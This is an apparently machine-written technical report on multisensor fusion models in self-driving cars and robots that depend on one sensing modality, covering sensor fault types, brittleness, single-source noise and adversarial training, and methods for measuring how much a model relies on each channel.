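# Learned systems that depend on a single sensing modality, and what happens when it degrades

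## Sensing modalities and the ways they fail

A sensing modality, or channel, is one kind of input to a machine, with its own sensor and its own ways of failing. Examples include camera images, sound, and proprioception, which is a robot's readings of its own joints, motors and pose. Self-driving cars, robot arms and speech recognisers that also use video of the speaker's lips all run on models that learned from such inputs. Some of these systems have only one kind of sensor, while others have several but in practice use one. Both can fail badly when that sensor goes blind or stops updating, even if they cope well with a little noise across all their inputs.

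Much of the vocabulary comes from research on driving. A camera records colour, texture and lettering, but depth has to be estimated from geometry. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions with little information about what the surfaces look like. Radar does something similar with radio waves, at a coarser resolution, and also measures speed directly. In *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a systematic review of 65 studies of vehicle sensing, Viktor (2026) found that no modality was best in every case and that the ranking changed with the hardware, the weather, the distance and the measure of success.

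### From readings to a decision

A neural network usually handles each modality with an encoder, a stack of layers that turns raw readings into a list of numbers called features. Fusion is the step that combines information from the different modalities. Early fusion joins the inputs into one long vector at the start and feeds it to a single model. Late fusion runs a separate model on each modality and combines only their outputs. *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) uses a simple version of late fusion in which each of M models outputs a probability for every class and the system takes the average, (1/M) Σ ŷₘ. If a sensor drops out, the system averages the outputs of the remaining models. Joint, or intermediate, fusion combines the encoders' features partway through the network and trains all the parts together. *MILES* (2025) describes this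 as the most common arrangement.

Attention-based fusion uses weights that the network computes anew for each input. In cross-attention, the network computes a weight for every piece of one channel relative to each piece of the other, such as an image patch, and adds the weighted pieces to that patch. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reviews this design among others.

A network built for two inputs still needs a substitute when one is missing. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists the usual ones: a special masking token, a stream of zeros, or a "null" vector learned in training. A covered camera, by contrast, still delivers a black image, and the encoder computes features from it as it would from any other image unless another part of the system intervenes.

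Training adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, to reduce a loss, which is a score of how wrong an output is. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The training procedure computes the loss on a batch of examples, makes a small change to each parameter to lower it, and repeats. An ordinary loss has no term for which sensors the model relied on. If every sensor works in every training example, and either the camera or the lidar is enough to get the answer right, a model that uses one of them can score as well as a model that uses both.

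### One sensor, or several with one in use

One form of dependence on a single modality comes from hardware, as in driver-assistance systems that use only cameras. If all the lenses are covered, the system no longer receives any information about the road, and no amount of training can recover it.

A car with a camera, a lidar and a radar can still depend on a single sensor, because its network may have learned to take nearly all its information from the lidar. *Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models* (Mohta, Chou and colleagues, 2021), a study from Uber's self-driving group, gives the example of a system that relies on a dominant lidar by day and ignores its other sensors. A 2022 analysis, summarised in *Partitioner Guided Modal Learning Framework* (2025), found that in a class of late-fusion networks the modalities compete during training,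 and the encoders end up concentrating on only some of them. If the lidar in such a car fails, the other sensors still provide the information, but the model has not learned to use it. Better training can help with that. On a clear day with every sensor working, the car's outputs may give no hint of the problem.

### A catalogue of faults

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes a fault from the error and failure it can cause. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail; an error is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one; a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. For example, a loose connector is a fault, the frame that never arrives is an error, and the emergency brake that does not fire is a failure. Strictly, rain is not a fault under this definition, because a camera in a downpour is working as designed.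 *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, as perception researchers tend to, and counts bad weather as a fault too. It catalogues faults in cameras, lidars and radars, and supplies 94 software routines that simulate these faults in recorded drives. The routines' severity settings are not calibrated against damaged sensors, so the catalogue is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much harm it does.

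For a learned system, what matters most is the form in which the fault reaches the model.

| Fault | What the channel delivers | A physical cause | How it looks in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | The true signal plus random error | A worn lidar detector that adds spurious points | Visible scatter, if it is strong |
| Bias or drift | A signal with a constant or slowly growing offset | Heat or vibration that shifts a sensor on its mount | Plausible |
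| Partial occlusion | A good signal with a region missing | Mud on a lens or lidar window | Clear in the affected region, easy to miss in totals |
| Blackout | Nothing usable: a black image or an empty point cloud | A hand over the lens, a lighting outage | Usually obvious |
| Freeze | An old reading, over and over | A communication fault that stops updates | Each frame looks valid |
| Intermittent loss | Good readings with gaps | A connector that vibration has loosened, lost data packets | Gaps in the timestamps |

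The same cause can produce different types of failure in different sensors. When a camera's software driver crashes, Possenti and colleagues' routine repeats the last healthy frame, which is a freeze. For a lidar, the same crash produces an empty point cloud, which is a blackout.

Faults that look like valid data are more worrying than obvious ones. Viktor points out that a fully blocked camera is fairly easy to detect, whereas a small drift in calibration yields believable measurements that are all slightly in the wrong place. Each lidar point still looks sensible but no longer falls on the pixel that shows the same object.

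A frozen reading can also mislead because it was correct when the sensor took it. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BLACKOUT VS. FREEZE* on two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They froze the image from the robot's wrist camera and compared the direction of the commanded movements with those under normal input, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The median was 0.99 or higher over the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 it had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07, so the movements were no longer similar in direction to the normal ones. Blackout could change the movements immediately. A monitor that checked only the first second or so of the robot's behaviour might have missed the freeze.

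A delay is similar to a freeze but milder. The longest delay in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit is eight frames, or 0.8 seconds for a camera running at ten frames a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 11 metres in that time.

Even the obvious faults can be hard to identify. A lidar facing open ground returns few points even when it works properly. Mud that blocks one sector of its view can leave the total number of points within the normal range, as Viktor notes, so a check on the total would not detect that the car can't sense anything on one side.

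### What two sensors share

Suppose a camera and a lidar both point at a car thirty metres ahead at dusk. The image and the point cloud both show an outline with roughly the proportions of a car. The object's presence and shape are shared information, so either sensor can supply them if the other fails. The paint colour and the lettering on the door appear only in the image, and the precise distance only in the lidar returns. These details are complementary information, which is lost when the sensor that supplies it fails.

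As daylight fades, camera images become darker and noisier, but lidar emits its own light and measures geometry about as well as at noon. A system that can recognise a car's outline in the lidar points can still detect the car, but it cannot tell from those points whether the car is a police car.

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, put the distinction into a small linear model. The target y, the quantity to predict, is a sum of three parts:

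y = β₁ᵀz₁ + β₂ᵀz₂ + β₃ᵀz₃

Here z₁ comes only from the first source, z₂ only from the second, and z₃ from either; the β's weight each part by how much it matters. In the example, z₁ holds colour, z₂ holds depth, and z₃ holds whatever marks something as an object. If the camera fails, z₁ is lost, but z₃ is still in the lidar data.

In information theory, all the sensors together provide at least as much information about the target Y as any single sensor Xᵢ, or I(Y; X₁, …, Xₙ) ≥ I(Y; Xᵢ). An extra sensor therefore never reduces the information available, though a trained model may extract much less than the data contain. Two sensors with nothing in common might add the most information and still provide no backup if one fails, which is one reason Viktor warns against treating complementary sensors as redundant.

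### When one cause takes out several sensors

A second sensor helps if it keeps working when the first fails. It often does, because the two rely on different physics and sit in separate housings. Low sun can blind a camera while radar still measures range. Darkness impairs an ordinary camera but not lidar or radar, and Kim and Ghosh observe that something that disturbs a camera lens need not affect any other device.

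Suppose a camera and a lidar are each out of action for one hour in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both are out for one hour in a million. A power fault that disables both for one hour in a hundred thousand would make the time when both are out about eleven times as long.

Ordinary weather and dirt can degrade several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues list rain, airborne dust and dirt on the protective covers as affecting all three of their sensors. Raindrops scatter the light that cameras and lidars need, and water on a radar's cover weakens its signal, although radar is usually least affected by bad weather. Fog mainly affects the camera and the lidar. According to Viktor, snow can lower image contrast, alter lidar echoes, hide the edges of the road and degrade satellite positioning all at once. Adding a second lidar helps little, since it is exposed to the same weather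 and dirt.

Other common causes lie inside the vehicle. Several sensors may share a power supply, a communication line or a central processor. They also share a calibration, the stored record of where each sensor sits relative to the others, which fusion needs to match a lidar point to a pixel. A knock to the mounting can spoil that match while each sensor still appears healthy on its own. Possenti and colleagues add pairs of faults that compound each other, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses along the crack. They derived these pairs by combining entries from their own list, so it is an open question how often the pairs occur on real roads.

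### Brittleness

A system is brittle when it loses performance out of proportion to the information it has lost. The size of the drop alone does not show whether a system is brittle, because some of the drop may be unavoidable without the missing sensor.

The Uber experiments show the difference between losing useful information and brittleness. Mohta and colleagues trained a model on lidar, camera and radar to detect road users and predict their movement. Its average precision for vehicles, a detection score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, was 85.8. A second model trained without radar also scored 85.8, so radar added almost no useful information for this task. Yet when they removed radar from the first model, its score fell to 81.2 because the model was brittle. When they removed the camera instead, the score for cyclists within the camera's field of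 view fell by almost the same amount, from 79.1 to 74.6. A model trained without a camera scored only 74.5 there, so this drop came from losing the camera's useful information.

Most results combine the effects of lost information and of how the model learned. Without radar, the same model's error in predicting a vehicle's position three seconds ahead rose from 36.0 to 41.3 centimetres. The model that never had radar had an error of 37.3 centimetres. About 1.3 centimetres of the rise therefore reflects lost information, and the other 4.0 reflects how the first model had learned. This division is formalised as the split between unavoidable and avoidable loss. The 4.0 may be an underestimate, since a better radar-free model would lower the 37.3 benchmark.

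These tests remove a whole sensor at once. Viktor says researchers often do this because it is easy to reproduce, but many faults in the field develop gradually and affect only part of the view. Of the 65 studies in his review, 23 ran an explicit experiment with degraded sensing, and only 9 of those fully specified how severe the degradation was.

The definition of brittleness also applies to machines with a single sensor. A camera-only robot is brittle if a smear over a twentieth of the lens stops it when the rest of the picture still shows what it needs. Stopping in a total blackout doesn't make it brittle, because it has lost all its sensory input.

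## Losing one channel compared with noise in every channel

When a model combines many sensor readings that are each slightly wrong, the errors partly cancel, but when a sensor fails, the model immediately loses everything that sensor contributed.

The distinction is older than deep learning. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) contrasts two imaginary adversaries from work on robust classifiers. One can shift the whole input by a limited distance, and does the most harm by moving it straight towards the boundary between two classes. The other can delete a limited number of features, and picks the most informative ones. There is no particular reason to expect that training a classifier against small shifts will help it cope with deletions.

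### Many perfect answers on clean data

The linear model of Kim and Ghosh, y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃, is small enough to work through by hand. As before, the camera (source 1) delivers colour, z₁, and the lidar (source 2) delivers depth, z₂. Each also delivers its own copy of the shared part, z₃. A fusion model multiplies each of these four readings by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = (β₁z₁ + g₁z₃) + (β₂z₂ + g₂z₃)

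The left bracket comes from the camera and the right one from the lidar. On clean data the two copies of z₃ are identical, so the prediction is exact whenever g₁ + g₂ = β₃.

In an example invented for this report, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 3, and the z's are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Kim and Ghosh's paper uses symbols instead of numbers. A model that ignored both sensors and always guessed the average would have an expected squared error of 1² + 2² + 3² = 14, which is a baseline for the other errors.

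The model can take all of z₃ from the lidar (g₁ = 0, g₂ = 3), all of it from the camera (g₁ = 3, g₂ = 0), or half from each (g₁ = g₂ = 1.5). All three have zero error on clean data, so the split training reaches depends on other factors, such as which source is easier to learn from.

### Two kinds of noise, two best splits

Noise can be modeled as an independent random error with variance σ² in each reading. If only the camera is noisy, the prediction is off by β₁ε₁ + g₁ε₃, where ε₁ and ε₃ are the errors in its two readings. The expected squared error is σ²(β₁² + g₁²). Noise in the lidar alone gives σ²(β₂² + g₂²), and noise in both sensors gives the sum of the two.

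With σ² = 1, the errors are:

| g₁ (camera), g₂ (lidar) | Noise in camera only | Noise in lidar only | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 9.5 |
| 2, 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Training for all-source noise means minimizing the number in the last column. Only g₁² + g₂² can change, and it is smallest when both weights are 1.5. But that leaves the lidar as a weak point, with an error of 6.25 compared with 3.25 for the camera, because the lidar carries half of z₃ in addition to the weight of 2 on depth, which only it can supply.

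Kim and Ghosh argue that a fusion model should degrade about equally whichever source is disturbed. A detector that withstands noise in its images but collapses at any fault in the lidar is untrustworthy, in their view, because some conditions will defeat it every time. They define a loss, MAXSSN (for maximum single-source noise), that scores a model f by its worst case:

L_MAXSSN(f, ε) = maxᵢ L(y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, xₙ))

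It is the largest ordinary loss L found by adding noise to each source in turn while leaving the others clean.

In the example, the worst single-source error is smallest when the two single-source errors are equal: 1 + g₁² = 4 + (3 − g₁)². This gives g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 1, and both errors are 5. Some of the weight on z₃ has moved to the camera because the camera carries less other weight. The worst single-source error falls from 6.25 to 5, while the error under all-source noise rises from 9.5 to 10. The two aims therefore conflict, although the increase here is small.

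Kim and Ghosh's general solution has the same form. As long as β₁² and β₂² differ by less than β₃², the best weight for source 1 is

g₁ = ½ β₃ (1 + (β₂² − β₁²)/β₃²)

and g₂ is the remainder. If the difference is larger, all of the shared weight goes to the source whose complementary part matters less. Suppose depth had a weight of 4 in place of 2. The best split for single-source noise would then be 3 and 0, with errors of 10 for the camera and 16 for the lidar. No choice of g₁ and g₂ can bring the lidar's error below 16, because that is the price of noise in the depth reading itself. An equal split would give 18.25.

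### When a source goes silent

If someone covers the camera and both of its readings become zero, the prediction shrinks to β₂z₂ + g₂z₃. It loses the terms β₁z₁ + g₁z₃, so the expected squared error is β₁² + g₁². Losing the lidar instead gives an expected squared error of β₂² + g₂². These are the formulas for noise with σ² = 1, so in this model losing a channel does as much damage as adding noise as strong as the signal.

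Suppose the readings from both sensors have mild noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 (σ² = 0.01). The model that takes all of z₃ from the lidar then has an error of 0.14, or 1 per cent of the 14 that guessing would give, and the evenly split model has an error of 0.095. In a test with this noise, the two would look almost equally robust. If the lidar fails, however, the evenly split model's error rises to 6.25, while the lidar-dependent model's rises to 13, or 93 per cent of the error from guessing, even though the camera still provides a perfect copy of z₃.

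Each of these errors has two parts. If the camera fails, colour is lost, and even the best possible model without a camera, which predicts 2z₂ + 3z₃, is wrong by z₁. Its error of β₁² = 1 is the unavoidable loss. The remaining g₁² is the avoidable loss, which arises because the model took some of z₃ from the camera when the lidar could have supplied all of it. If the lidar fails, the unavoidable loss is β₂² = 4 and the avoidable loss is g₂².

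More generally, write R for the lowest error that any model can reach with all channels, R₋ᵢ for the lowest error without channel i, and E₋ᵢ for the error of a particular trained model when channel i fails. Then

E₋ᵢ − R = (R₋ᵢ − R) + (E₋ᵢ − R₋ᵢ)

The first bracket on the right is the unavoidable loss, and the second is the avoidable loss. Nobody knows R₋ᵢ exactly for a real task, so researchers estimate it by training a separate model without the channel, as Mohta and colleagues did with radar.

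In the example, the lidar-dependent model has an avoidable loss of 9 if the lidar fails and none if the camera fails. An even split makes the loss 2.25 in both cases. The split that is best for single-source noise, 2 and 1, makes it 4 if the camera fails and 1 if the lidar fails, so losing the camera is more harmful than with an even split. This split equalises the total error, including the part that no training could remove.

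Fixed weights cannot remove all of the avoidable loss. For it to be zero for both sensors, g₁ and g₂ would both have to be zero, but they must add up to 3, so the two avoidable losses together are at least 4.5. A system that could tell which sensor had failed could move the whole weight of 3 to the other, leaving only the unavoidable loss. Modality dropout, which randomly removes whole channels during training, at least makes g₁² and g₂² count in the training loss.

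Kim and Ghosh do not discuss frozen readings, but their model extends to them easily. If the camera keeps delivering old values of z₁ and z₃, and ρ is the correlation between an old value and the current one, the expected squared error is 2(1 − ρ)(β₁² + g₁²). Just after the freeze, ρ is close to 1 and the error is close to 0. Once ρ falls below one half, the error is larger than in a blackout, and when the old values are no longer correlated with the current ones, it is twice as large. The error can exceed that of a blackout because a stale reading adds a wrong term to the sum, whereas a zero only leaves one out. The small error just after the freeze fits the slow onset that Suh and colleagues observed in robots with a frozen wrist camera, though their models are far from linear.

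### Training a car detector on noise in one sensor

Nobody can set g₁ and g₂ by hand in a deep network, because nobody knows which of its parameters handle shared information, so Kim and Ghosh changed the training data instead. Their main algorithm, TRAINSSN, alternates between clean and noisy examples. On each noisy step, it makes one copy of the batch for each source, with noise in that source alone, runs the network on every copy, and updates the parameters using only the copy with the highest loss. The clean steps are meant to preserve normal performance. A variant that needs less computation, TRAINSSNALT, skips the search for the highest loss and adds noise to each source in turn. For comparison, TRAINASN adds noise to every source at once, which is the usual way to train for robustness.

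They tested all three on AVOD, an existing detector that finds cars from camera images and an overhead view of the lidar points. They used 3,712 frames for training and 3,769 for testing from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The camera noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 191 for each pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. The lidar noise had a standard deviation of 15 centimetres for each coordinate of a point. The main measure was the lower of two average-precision scores, one with only the camera disturbed and one with only the lidar disturbed.

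The original detector averages the camera and lidar features position by position. Noise training barely affected its 3D detection score on clean data at the easiest of KITTI's three difficulty levels, which was 76.41 without noise training, 75.96 after training on all-source noise, and 76.28 after TRAINSSN. With one sensor disturbed, the worst score was 47.41 without noise training, 61.53 after all-source noise, and 71.65 after TRAINSSN. The difference between the two sensors' scores shrank from 26.70 points without noise training to 14.48 after all-source noise and 3.71 after TRAINSSN. The simple rotation matched the search for the highest loss, with a worst score of 71.66.

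The linear analysis would lead one to expect this, but with TRAINSSN the clean 3D score at the moderate level fell from 72.74 to 67.10, a drop that does not appear in the easy scores. Kim and Ghosh describe clean performance as preserved, apart from a small decrease at the moderate level in locating cars on an overhead map, where the score fell from 86.49 to 79.60.

They also designed a latent ensemble layer, which learns which feature maps (grids of values, each for one learned feature) to mix when fusing the sensors. Plain averaging combines, for example, the camera's fifth map with the lidar's fifth map, whether or not the two are related. In the latent ensemble layer, each output map is φ(Σₖ wₖ[z]ₖ), where [z]ₖ runs over all the maps from both sensors, the w's are learned weights, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them towards zero,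 so each output draws on only a few maps and some can remain specific to one sensor. Without any noise training, this layer raised the worst single-source score from 47.41 to 61.97.

With the new layer, however, all-source training outperformed TRAINSSN, 74.24 to 68.16, on the measure that TRAINSSN was meant to improve. The table shows this result with the others for easy 3D detection. "Later layers only" means that Kim and Ghosh first trained the detector on clean data, then retrained only the fusion layers and those after them.

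| Fusion and type of noise | Disturbed | No noise training | All-source training | TRAINSSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, random noise | Worst single sensor | 47.41 | 61.53 | 71.65 |
| | Both sensors | 28.08 | 61.26 | 69.33 |
| Averaging, random noise, later layers only | Worst single sensor | 47.41 | 52.72 | 62.46 |
| | Both sensors | 28.08 | 68.58 | 60.73 |
| Latent ensemble, random noise | Worst single sensor | 61.97 | 74.24 | 68.16 |
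| | Both sensors | 46.79 | 74.24 | 67.69 |
| Concatenation, random noise, later layers only | Worst single sensor | 31.23 | 68.21 | 64.39 |
| | Both sensors | 16.50 | 69.21 | 62.05 |
| Latent ensemble, missing lines | Worst single sensor | 61.70 | 65.74 | 73.33 |
| | Both sensors | 36.13 | 71.30 | 64.88 |

Both kinds of noise training beat no noise training in every row, but neither was consistently better than the other. The conflict from the linear example appears most clearly when Kim and Ghosh kept plain averaging and retrained only the later layers, which left the encoders fixed and let the network change little except how it combined their features. In that setting, training on all-source noise scored better when both sensors were disturbed, and TRAINSSN scored better when only one was.

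When Kim and Ghosh trained the whole network with plain averaging, the conflict disappeared, and TRAINSSN did better even with noise in both sensors (69.33 against 61.26). The encoders can then learn features that are less affected by noise, which the linear model does not allow for. They suspect that noise in both sensors harmed feature learning and that averaging made this worse.

The linear analysis assumes concatenation, which places the two sets of features side by side. Kim and Ghosh again retrained only the later layers, so this setting is the closest to the linear model. Yet all-source training did better on easy 3D detection, even with only one sensor disturbed. Kim and Ghosh's explanation is that concatenation mixes a very large number of feature maps without limit, so the network needs stronger guidance in training. The advantage was narrow, and at the moderate and hard levels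 TRAINSSN had the better worst-sensor score by about half a point. With the latent ensemble layer, TRAINSSN led by about two points at the moderate level, and the two methods tied at the hard level.

For the last two rows of the table, Kim and Ghosh used a different kind of damage, keeping only 16 of the lidar's 64 laser lines and blacking out three of every four lines in the image. TRAINSSN was again clearly better with one sensor damaged, and all-source training was clearly better with both damaged. It seems safest to conclude that a detector should be trained on single-sensor faults if they will occur on the road, and that the best training mixture depends on the network. The experiment covers one detector and one class of object, and it doesn't include a complete blackout of either sensor. Its confidence intervals come from five repeated tests with fresh noise, so they don't show how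 much the scores would vary between training runs of the same network.

### Worst-case disturbances of one channel

Random noise is seldom the most harmful change that one could make to an input. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes in order to make the model fail. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, applied such changes to one channel at a time in systems with three. They define the single-source adversarial performance of a model f, for channel i, as the average over the data of

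max L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y), over all δ no larger than ε

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other channels, which stay clean. The smaller this loss, the more robust the model is to attacks on channel i.

A standard model that recognised kitchen actions from video frames, motion and sound failed when one channel was attacked, even though the other two were clean. It named the right verb in 59.0 per cent of clips normally, but in only 0.1 per cent after an attack on the video frames that changed each pixel by at most about 3 per cent of its range. Attacks on the motion or sound channel did similar damage. A model trained on only motion and sound reached 55.8 per cent, so about 3 points of the drop were unavoidable without the video frames, and nearly all of the rest was avoidable.

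The linear model shows why. It sums the contributions of all the channels, with no limit on how far one contribution can shift the sum in the wrong direction. A dead channel adds nothing to the sum, whereas an attacked one adds strong evidence for a wrong answer. Averaging the outputs of three separate models did not help either, because one extreme output can still move the mean across the decision boundary.

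The attacker in these tests knew every parameter of the model. But when the video frames were the target, attacks computed on a model that used only those frames, without any knowledge of the fusion, still left verb accuracy at 1.3 per cent. These results show how bad a disturbance of a given size could be. Ordinary faults of the same size, such as mud on a lens, will usually be much less damaging because they are not chosen to do the most harm.

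Kim and Ghosh had worked out the adversarial case for their linear model but did not test it. Their classifier uses only the sign of the weighted sum, and the attacker can change each reading by at most ε. An attack on source 1 can move the sum by up to ε(|β₁| + |g₁|), and an attack on source 2 by up to ε(|β₂| + |g₂|). With the weights from the example, these limits are ε(1 + g₁) for the camera, ε(2 + g₂) for the lidar, and 6ε for both together, whatever the split. The best split against single-source attacks is again g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 1, which limits each attack to 3ε.

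From the symbolic version of this example, Kim and Ghosh conclude that ordinary adversarial training on all sources can protect just as well against attacks on one, provided that the complementary parts are reasonably balanced. But the training doesn't guarantee that balance. In the example, the all-source attack is equally strong for every split between 0 and 3, so training against it could end at 0 and 3 just as well as at 2 and 1. At 0 and 3, an attack on the lidar moves the sum by 5ε.

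Later theory has extended this to networks with learned encoders. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a minimum size that a disturbance must have before it can change the decision of a two-channel classifier. For a disturbance spread over both channels, it is

(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + b) / √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²)

ζ measures how clearly a channel separates the right class from the closest competing class, c is the weight of that channel in the decision, τ is the most that ζ can change per unit of disturbance, and b is a constant. For a disturbance in channel 1 alone, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes c₁τ₁.

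As an invented example, suppose the numerator is 12, c₁τ₁ is 4 and c₂τ₂ is 1. The model is then certain to withstand any disturbance smaller than 3 in channel 1, smaller than 12 in channel 2, or smaller than 2.91 across both. Nearly all of its vulnerability lies in channel 1, so making channel 2 less sensitive would hardly help. A model is therefore most vulnerable when it puts a heavy weight on a sensitive channel. The same work found a similar imbalance on a collection of video clips with sound, where attacks on the audio did more damage than equally large attacks on the images, both under standard training and under three methods meant to make the model more robust.

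Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, measured the same imbalance inside a network. They disturbed the features of one channel at a time, by the same fraction of their overall size, and again found that some channels were much more vulnerable than others. To a first approximation, the damage from disturbing a channel is proportional to the size of its features multiplied by the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises as the features change. Their training method penalises the gradients, so that the channels with the steepest gradients are corrected most. They report robustness gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 per cent on three datasets. Kim and Ghosh's argument for balance, which was about random noise, seems to hold here too.

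### What the linear model leaves out

The linear example used noise of the same strength in every reading, but real channels have no common unit. Kim and Ghosh admit that it is hard to say how much pixel noise equals a given error in a lidar point. Even inside a network, equally strong noise can do more harm in one channel than in another. In *MER-DG* (2026), which used video and sound from the same kitchen recordings, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered a standard model's accuracy by 3.37 points when added to the video features and by 1.91 points when added to the audio features. Doubling the noise in the video features increased the loss to 7.95 points.

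A more serious limitation is the assumption that noise in the two sources is always independent. Suppose fog hides the same object from the camera and the lidar, so that both copies of z₃ are wrong by the same amount ε₃. The resulting error, (g₁ + g₂)ε₃, is always 3ε₃. With σ² = 1, the total error is 14 however the weights are split between the sensors. *MambaFusion* (2026), a recent camera-and-lidar detector, fits this pattern. It was well ahead of older detectors when the sensors kept working but their data was corrupted, and only modestly ahead when weather physically degraded both sensors.

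The errors from complete failures don't add up either. In the linear example with an even split, losing only the camera gives an error of 3.25 and losing only the lidar gives 6.25, for a sum of 9.5, but losing both at once gives 14. The extra 4.5 is the benefit of having a backup, because either sensor can still supply part of z₃ when the other fails.

*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-and-lidar detectors on driving scenes with 16 kinds of simulated corruption. Losing some of the camera views or a large share of the lidar echoes had little effect, but the two losses together did substantial damage. A test that disables one sensor at a time would miss this. Removing some of the lidar's beams, however, was harmful even with clean images. Scores on clean data were a poor guide to robustness. The detector with the best clean score, 74.00, kept 62 per cent of it on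 average across the corruptions, while another that started at 72.90 kept 67 per cent.

Finally, the lidar's contribution in the linear model is the same whether or not the camera is working. A deep network can mix the channels early, so that the features it computes from one depend on the other. Losing the camera can then reduce how well the network uses a working lidar. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* reports evidence for this from models that combine images and text. It compares the scores of a two-channel model with both inputs, the same kind of model with the image missing, and a model trained on text alone. The effect of the missing image was especially strong in networks with explicit interaction between the channels. It was among the largest measured for cross-attention on a task of judging whether a picture supports a sentence. The text was intact, so part of the harm came from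 how the networks had learned to process it alongside an image.

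## Measuring how much a system depends on each channel

The most direct way to measure how much a trained model depends on a channel is an ablation test. Researchers score the model on a test set with every channel intact, then replace one channel with a substitute that carries no information about the scene and score the same model again on the same examples. The drop in score measures how much the model depends on that channel, and the channel whose replacement causes the largest drop is the dominant modality.

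Corrupting a channel instead of removing it also shows how much a system depends on it. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested models that take text, video and sound in this way. They lost 22 per cent of their accuracy on average when the text was corrupted, 7 per cent when the video was corrupted, and at most 1 per cent when the sound was corrupted.

How much a model seems to depend on a channel varies with the questions used to test it. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) replaced the sound of video clips with silence. On questions about the picture, accuracy fell by about 1 to 5 per cent. On questions about the missing sound, the models often answered from the picture anyway.

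A score also requires correct answers to compare with, which a robot at work doesn't have. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) avoids this by measuring how far the model's output moves when it loses channel i:

dᵢ = ‖π − π₋ᵢ‖₁

Here π is the list of raw class scores with all channels, π₋ᵢ is the list without channel i, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. This measure needs no labels, but it doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse.

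Removing one channel at a time can understate a channel's importance when another can replace it. Suppose a detector scores 80 with a camera, a lidar or both, and 0 with neither. Removing either sensor leaves the score at 80, so both would appear useless. The Shapley value, which *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* also reports, corrects for this by averaging how much a channel adds to the score over every order in which the channels could be added. Here each sensor adds 80 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets 40. This method requires testing every combination of channels, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra channel.

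### What to put in the channel's place

Besides zeros or a learned null vector, the substitute might be the channel's average reading, random noise or a reading from another example. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that the choice matters because most of these can produce inputs the model never saw in training. The drop in performance may then reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs rather than how much the missing channel contributed. The paper distinguishes deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which adds misleading information.

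When a channel's input is replaced with zeros to test how much a system depends on it, the zeros can easily pass for a real reading. To a robot arm, a joint angle of zero is a valid pose. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which concerns the inner workings of language models, notes that the zero point is arbitrary and favors averages or values from other inputs, because they keep a network closer to its usual state. An average removes only what varies between examples, so whatever is constant remains.

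The malware detector in *Malformer* (2026) converts each program into text, a graph, sound and an image, with an encoder for each. When the researchers set the image encoder's output to zero, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, to 97.9 per cent. Giving the encoder an image of all zeros or all ones, however, heavily skewed the detector's predictions. The detector was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values inside the network to zero, so training had prepared it for a zeroed output. It had not been prepared for a blank image, which may have resembled the padding that normally reflects a program's size.

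Zeros are not always so harmful. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) used a vision-language model's image-free output to correct its normal answers. With one model on part of one test for invented details, zeroed image features worked about as well for this as a vector trained to represent "no image", scoring 3.55 overall against 3.48. Shuffled features scored 3.22 and noise 3.15.

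Some researchers give a system contradictory inputs, such as a picture with a caption that belongs to another picture. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) treats these tests as a separate family from deletion tests, and says that reliance on accuracy has led to inconsistent findings across studies. A contradiction test measures which channel prevails when channels conflict, and its result can differ from that of a deletion test.

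For a physical sensor, the best substitute for normal input is what the sensor would output under the fault being studied. Black images simulate a covered lens, and repeating an old frame simulates a frozen camera. Zeroed features simulate neither, because they represent a system that has already detected the fault and switched the encoder off.

### Comparison with a model that never had the channel

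Even with a well-chosen substitute, the drop in performance includes both unavoidable and avoidable loss. Separating the two requires a second model trained without the channel, like Mohta and colleagues' radar-free model. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for nine network designs on each of three datasets, or 27 settings in total. All the tasks were yes-or-no questions about a text and an image: whether a meme is hateful, whether a picture supports a sentence, and a medical question about a chest X-ray and its report.

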